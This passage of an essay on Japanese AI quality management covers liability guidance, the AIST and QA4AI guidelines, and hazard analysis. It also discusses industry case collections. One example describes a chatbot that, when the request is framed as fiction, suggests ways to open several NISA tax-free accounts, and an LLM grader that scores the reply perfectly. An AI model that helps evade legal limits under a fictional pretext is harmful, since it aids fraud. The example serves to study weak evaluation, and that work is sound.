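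The essay's last demand is that society face trade-offs it has left vague, such as how much safety to give up so that a car can move. Fair hiring is another example. An employer can ignore applicants' sex, or can check whether women make up the same share of hires as of applicants. An employer can meet one of these standards and fail the other, so someone has to decide which kind of fairness counts.

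Maruyama is right that engineers shouldn't quietly settle such questions when they write a utility function. But he doesn't say who should settle them or how, and a duty to speak honestly doesn't establish whom an injured person can sue.

### Who pays

Maruyama's legal remarks at the 2017 workshop concerned copyright, but other participants raised product liability. Fukushima opened by asking how product liability and recall law would apply to systems whose quality nobody can guarantee. Mikiya Tani, head of NEC's security research laboratory, said that NEC found it hard to promise a customer any particular accuracy, and that the parties often had to sign a contract before they knew whether the system would work. He also asked how far a carmaker would be liable for a faulty self-driving program.

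Souichirou Kozuka, a law professor at Gakushuin University, gave an answer in the 2018 issue of NII Today that resembles Maruyama's point about bugs. He said the law requires a product to have the safety it should ordinarily provide, not complete safety, which no manufacturer has ever been able to guarantee. Rocket makers, for example, build in several ways to abort a launch. Kozuka thought people first had to discuss what level of safety products that contain AI should ordinarily provide.

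Japanese courts have still decided few cases. In April 2026 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き*, a guide to how existing civil liability law might apply to AI. It deals mainly with two routes to compensation:

- Under product liability, the maker of a defective product pays even if it was not careless. The Japanese law covers only movable goods, so it applies to a robot with AI inside but not to the software alone. The EU's revised directive, in force since December 2024, does cover software.
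- Under negligence, the injured person has to show that someone could have foreseen the harm and failed in a duty to prevent it.

For negligence, the ministry distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that people rely on to act in their place. When AI only assists, the user generally answers for the final decision. The ministry compares this to a 2018 case in which a driver followed a satellite navigation system down a narrow road and scraped the car on overhanging trees. The court did not hold the makers liable, because the driver was supposed to judge the road. Developers still have to explain their product's limits and sometimes design safeguards into it.

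When AI acts in place of a person, there may be no human decision to judge. The ministry's model for this situation is a 2003 Supreme Court ruling on cash machines. Under that ruling, a bank whose machine pays a thief escapes blame only if it took proper care, as far as possible, in setting up and running the whole system. Companies that rely on AI would be judged in a similar way.

This gives process quality a legal importance that Maruyama's argument leaves out. A sealed test may be better evidence of how well a product works, but a court deciding on negligence will consider what the company did. According to the ministry, checking a supplier's certification and obtaining the supplier's results on performance and risks may count in a company's favour, though neither step alone decides whether the company was negligent. Following guidelines doesn't decide it either, and the AIST guideline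 of 2020 is voluntary.

In *AI ネットワークと製造物責任* ("AI networks and product liability"), Susumu Hirano of Chuo University warns that a manufacturer that has to pay for an accident may fail to recover the money from the company that supplied the AI, because it can't prove that the AI was the cause. Sealed test results would help only a little, because they could show how often a component fails, but not whether it failed on the day of the accident.

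## What part did he play in Japan's quality guidelines, and why does he now want collections of cases?

The Japanese guidelines on AI quality developed mostly in parallel with Maruyama's work rather than from it. He called for a national effort on quality standards in 2017 and helped found the research community for the subject, but he was not on the committee that wrote the first AIST guideline. In 2024 he argued that companies would gain more from collections of worked cases than from general guidelines.

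### From the workshop to the guidelines

At the JST workshop in December 2017, Maruyama backed Nakajima's plan for a world standard and proposed a project on patterns for combining learned and hand-written software. For example, rules might filter a model's output or check its training data. According to JST, he complained that the science ministry didn't fund systems engineering, and suggested that Japan's weakness in the field had caused its industry to decline. Akira Maeda replied that quality standards might suit the economy ministry better, since few academics would volunteer to work on standardisation.

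The work did go to AIST, a research institute under the economy ministry, but probably not because of the workshop. AIST had been interested in AI quality since about 2015, according to Yutaka Oiwa's slides *AIセーフティに関する取り組み* (2026). In 2018 it set up a committee with quality managers and AI developers from more than ten companies, and the committee has met almost every week since. In its March 2018 report on the workshop, JST wrote that it had heard AIST had already begun to study quality standards.

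The first edition of the AIST guideline, dated June 2020, lists 15 committee members. Neither Maruyama nor anyone else from Preferred Networks appears on that list or among the authors. Nakajima, whose idea Maruyama had praised, chaired the committee. Kuwajima of DENSO, who had examined how far conventional quality measures apply to machine learning, was also a member.

The workshop led more directly to JST's *Toward New-generation Software Engineering to Guarantee Safety and Reliability of AI Application* (2018), a proposal for research on "AI software engineering". JST wrote that this was roughly what people in Japan called machine learning systems engineering. It asked the government to study safety standards and third-party evaluation. JST thought industry would gather the knowledge that engineers gain in practice anyway, so the state should give priority to academic work on theory. Maruyama's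 later call for case collections suggests that he thought industry needed more help gathering practical knowledge than JST had expected.

His own efforts went into MLSE, the special interest group in the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology, of which he was president at the time of the workshop. He and his colleagues launched MLSE in 2017. He also co-edited the 2019 magazine feature on machine learning engineering and, with Fuyuki Ishikawa and others, a 2022 book of the same name. In December 2022 he looked back on MLSE's first five years in a keynote at the Asia-Pacific Software Engineering Conference (APSEC). In the abstract, he promises to review what the community had and hadn't achieved, but doesn't say which goals it had missed. He gave a partial answer two years later, when he wrote that companies still needed a lot of trial and error to apply the quality guidelines to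 real projects.

### What the guidelines contain

AIST's committee divided quality into three layers. Quality in use is what the finished product's users experience, such as a car that doesn't hit things. External quality is what the rest of the system needs from its learned component. Internal quality is what the component's developers can measure or build in.

The first edition has three external qualities, which are avoiding risk, performing well overall, and fairness, and eight internal ones. Developers have to analyse the requirements and design the data well enough, and the data sets have to be complete in their coverage and uniform. The model has to be accurate and stable, so that small changes to an input don't change its output much. The program has to be sound, and the system's quality has to be maintained once it is running.

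A company chooses a level for each external quality, then uses a table to look up the level it needs for each internal quality. The table has six levels for risk avoidance. The committee set requirements for the lower three and marked the upper three, where failure would do the most harm, for further study.

To find the internal qualities, the committee worked backwards from a single wrong answer. Had the designers considered this kind of situation? Did the training and test data cover it? Did the model get similar inputs right? Did it get this one right when the system first went into service? Was the program itself faulty? These questions produced seven of the eight qualities. The committee added the eighth, uniformity, because developers who want to avoid rare disasters may deliberately overfill the training data with dangerous situations, which can lower the model's overall performance.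 In the invented example of the child behind the bus, thousands of extra recordings of such children might make the car safer but also make it brake for no reason on ordinary trips.

The QA4AI consortium had published its guideline a year earlier, in May 2019. It has five axes, each with a checklist: data integrity, model robustness, system quality, process agility and customer expectation. Engineers check, for instance, whether their training and evaluation data are independent, and whether they have limited how much the system depends on AI. Maruyama's documented role is as a user of the guideline, which he and two colleagues drew on for a machine tool.

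In his 2024 conference paper on best practices, Maruyama says that the AIST guideline deals with the learned component and the QA4AI guideline with the whole system. AIST's committee had described them almost the other way round, with the QA4AI guideline as a reference book for engineers who want to improve the learned component and its own as a way for companies to work out what the whole product needs. Both descriptions have some basis, because the AIST guideline starts from the whole product but sets its detailed requirements for the component. Still, a company choosing between the two could easily be confused.

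Maruyama also complains that some qualities don't apply everywhere, such as fairness in a machine that makes no decisions about people. The guidelines change so often that he doubts a static document can be the main basis for quality management. His own paper illustrates this problem, because it cites the fourth edition of the AIST guideline but describes three external and eight internal qualities, as in the first edition. The third edition (2022) had already raised the numbers to five and nine by adding privacy, AI security and the validity of data.

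The fourth edition of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* came out in December 2023 and is still the latest listed on AIST's page. AIST then published *生成AI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2025), a guideline for generative AI, and *マルチモーダルAI品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2026), for models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. SmartHR's *LLMを搭載したプロダクトの品質保証の模索と学び* (2025) links to an edition of the QA4AI guidelines dated April 2025. Oiwa, who edited the first AIST guideline, admits that ChatGPT made AI mysterious again and that the technology is moving too fast. AIST has responded with separate guidelines for each kind of technology, but Maruyama wants advice for each field of use.

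### Listing what must not happen

Maruyama's argument for this starts from the meaning of "quality". Manufacturers once used the word to mean that every copy of a product was the same. When people began to apply it to services as well, it came to mean how well a product's characteristics meet the customer's expectations. Quality in this sense depends on the people involved as well as the product. He thinks this matters especially for machine learning, because the word "AI" gives some people exaggerated hopes and others exaggerated fears. He adds that alignment, or how well an AI system's behaviour fits what people want, can be seen broadly as one attribute of quality.

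An awkward consequence of Maruyama's definition is that a supplier can raise quality by persuading customers to expect less. Sometimes the supplier should do this, as when a customer has mistaken a statistical model for a general intelligence. But a system that does what its customer expects can still harm someone else, which is a large part of the worry about alignment. The definition can cover such harm because it includes the expectations of all stakeholders, though Maruyama doesn't say whose should take priority when they conflict.

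The practical difficulty is again that customers can rarely state their expectations in advance. Later experience with chatbots supports him. Asei Sugiyama of Citadel AI describes "criteria drift" in *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a set of cases from the AI Quality Management Initiative (AIQMI), whose members work on AI quality in companies. Experts who grade a chatbot's answers change their standards as they go, finding out what they want partly by seeing the answers.

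Maruyama therefore tells developers to list, as completely as they can, the things that must not happen, which he calls hazards. Developers estimate how likely each hazard is and how bad it would be, and use the resulting risk to decide what to do about it. Nobody can list every hazard, just as nobody could finish the coffee robot's utility function. But a gap in the hazard list does less damage, because a missing hazard just goes unmanaged, whereas an optimiser may exploit whatever its designers left out of its utility function.

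The AIQMI collection shows how three unnamed companies rank risks. One of them grades severity as follows:

| Grade | Harm to people | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|
| IV | death | threatens the company's survival |
| III | serious injury or hospital treatment | serious damage to the business |
| II | outpatient treatment | definite damage, too large to ignore |
| I | minor injury | slight loss of profit |
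| 0 | none | none expected |

The company also grades harm to human rights. It rates a violation of privacy or fairness that society would probably not accept at IV, the same grade as a death. Such a ranking is a value judgement, like the choice of a crash penalty, but it is written down, so others can dispute it.

Likelihood is harder to estimate. Another company's scale runs from more than one incident per 10,000 machine-years down to one or fewer per 100 million. By the statistical rule used earlier for sealed tests, showing the lowest rate with 95 per cent confidence would take 300 million machine-years without an incident. Engineers therefore have to estimate the likelihood of rare hazards mostly from engineering knowledge, and they know less about a learned component than about a mechanical part such as a valve.

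### Three ways of finding hazards

Maruyama compares three systems already in commercial use. The first is a factory machine tool with a learned component, which he takes from *Quality Assurance for ML Devices: A Risk-Based Approach*, a 2023 APSEC paper he wrote with Dominguez and Kawaai. The manufacturer managed quality from planning to shipment, but not during installation, operation or maintenance.

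The team used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers also use for aerospace machinery. They list the function of each part and ask what would happen if it were lost. This question is probably too narrow for a learned component, because a model often fails by giving a wrong answer while appearing to work normally. The team added prompts from the QA4AI guideline. After ranking the risks, they worked backwards from each one to look for other causes, and chose countermeasures by weighing the size of the risk against the cost of reducing it.

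Searching in both directions makes sense because a list of parts may not reveal a danger that several parts create together. Maruyama doesn't report how many hazards the extra steps uncovered, or whether the finished tool failed less often.

The second system, which Maruyama describes from a 2023 paper by Bito and colleagues, is an online service built on a statistical model of the human body. The model estimates how a large number of bodily measurements vary together, so other companies can use it in health products. To work out what could go wrong, the developers considered each group affected: the people whose data trained the model, the suppliers of the data sets, the companies building applications and the final users. A list of parts would miss much of what can go wrong, because the harm depends on what people do with the estimates. The developers paid particular attention to the law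 on medicines and medical devices, to what customers expected, and to being open about data and algorithms. They also covered the whole life of the service, including how to keep improving the model.

The third is a system that runs part of an oil refinery. Maruyama calls this system the first of its kind in the world. It adjusts the plant when the flow of raw material changes, and a mistake could shut the plant down or cause an accident. His source is a 2021 conference paper by Hirai and colleagues. Chemical engineers already had a method for such dangers, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which they take a quantity such as a flow or a pressure and ask what would happen if it rose above its set value.

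The refinery's engineers used HAZOP to set a permitted range for how far a valve may open, and ordinary rules keep the learned controller within it. In 2017, Maruyama had wanted researchers to study such combinations of learned and written software. These rules act as a guardrail that stops the controller from opening the valve too far, but they can't catch a setting that is within the range and wrong for the moment. Maruyama therefore overstates this a little when he says that the guardrail removes the hazards caused by the learned component. Its great advantage is that engineers can check a simple rule without understanding the model.

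### Are cases better than rules?

Maruyama concludes that collections of best practices would probably help more than further general guidelines. The designer of a new system would look for earlier systems that raised similar concerns and borrow their methods. He says that no formal method can find every hazard, so a project has to rely on the imagination of the people involved, and reading about other people's cases could extend that imagination.

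The three cases show that people find hazards differently in different fields, but they are weak evidence that cases work better than guidelines. Maruyama chose them from published accounts, one of which he co-wrote, and doesn't compare them with projects that relied on a general guideline alone.

Two of the three also used guidelines. The machine tool team used QA4AI's. The refinery team used the *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), in which the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes adapted AIST's guideline to chemical plants. Without AIST's general version, the ministries would have had to write theirs from scratch. Maruyama partly accepts this when he says that quality management works well if a field builds the lessons of the guidelines into its own methods.

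AIST's committee had expected guidelines to be used this way. It kept the first edition general to suit many applications, and assumed that users would write versions for their own fields. It also wanted clients to be able to write the guideline's requirements into contracts, suppliers to use them to estimate prices, and outside assessors to eventually test products against them. All of this requires terms that both sides share, which are hard to get from a case at someone else's factory.

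Yoshiki Seo of AIST adds, in *AIセーフティーとリスクマネジメントについて* (2025), that companies have to take risks to use AI at all, so he wants a standard for how much care is enough. This seems to be the best argument for general rules, because a case shows what one company did, but that company may have done too little and been lucky.

Newer systems strengthen the argument. In an annex to the fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントにおけるAIの新潮流への対応*, AIST's committee considers products built on another company's large model. Their developers need to know about the model's training data, for instance because the model may reproduce some of it almost word for word, but only the model's maker has that information. The committee wants makers to share what is needed and advises developers to choose models whose makers do. A common rule could settle what makers should disclose, which a collection of cases could not do because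 it would only show what some makers had chosen to disclose.

Case collections were not a new idea in 2024. A 2020 notice from the Fire and Disaster Management Agency accompanied the first plant guideline and a collection of results from plants that had introduced AI. A ministry summary of the 2021 revision lists seven worked examples, covering five uses, and a clearer account of how the guideline fits with HAZOP and FMEA. AIST had planned examples from the start, and published its *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* in July 2022 and a revised version in December 2023. The guide contains worked examples of the main guideline and sheets for planning and recording the work. Maruyama added the suggestion that cases should come first and should show how each field finds its hazards.

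The AIQMI collection of April 2026 is the closest thing to his proposal since then. Company staff founded the initiative in July 2024 because firms were duplicating one another's work, according to its notice *AI品質マネジメントイニシアティブの設立について* (2024). They arranged the collection by problem, with chapters on evaluating generative AI, ranking risks and training staff, so a refinery engineer couldn't look up refineries in it.

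One of its examples supports Maruyama well. Sugiyama imagines a chatbot that answers questions about NISA, Japan's tax-free investment accounts, which are limited to one per person. A user asks for ideas for a comic about someone who opens several to get round the limit. The chatbot suggests varying the spelling of the name or using relatives' names, a reply Sugiyama adapted from real model output. He then has a language model grade the reply. The grader gives it full marks when it has general instructions to judge whether a reply is relevant to the question, but zero when the rules of NISA and two descriptions of unacceptable replies are added. When Sugiyama adds the same material to the chatbot's own instructions, the chatbot refuses the request and explains why.

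The general measure failed because it left out what a bank employee would know. But one of the added descriptions rules out hints at forbidden conduct even in fiction, and this user had asked for exactly such hints in fiction. The improved score therefore doesn't show how the grader would handle a trick that nobody had described to it.

The chapter from Mitsubishi Electric suggests using both cases and rules. The company merged the kinds of risk named in various guidelines into a single table. Staff use these as headings in regular meetings, where they share anything that worries them, as if sticking notes on a board. They still carry out the usual formal assessments for product safety and security, and reuse countermeasures prepared in advance.

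None of the chapters describes a real accident or near miss. Companies have obvious reasons to keep these private, and even the three that explained how they rank risks did so anonymously. But Maruyama wants the cases to stop designers from overlooking fatal hazards, so designers would need to read about systems that failed as well as methods that seemed to work.
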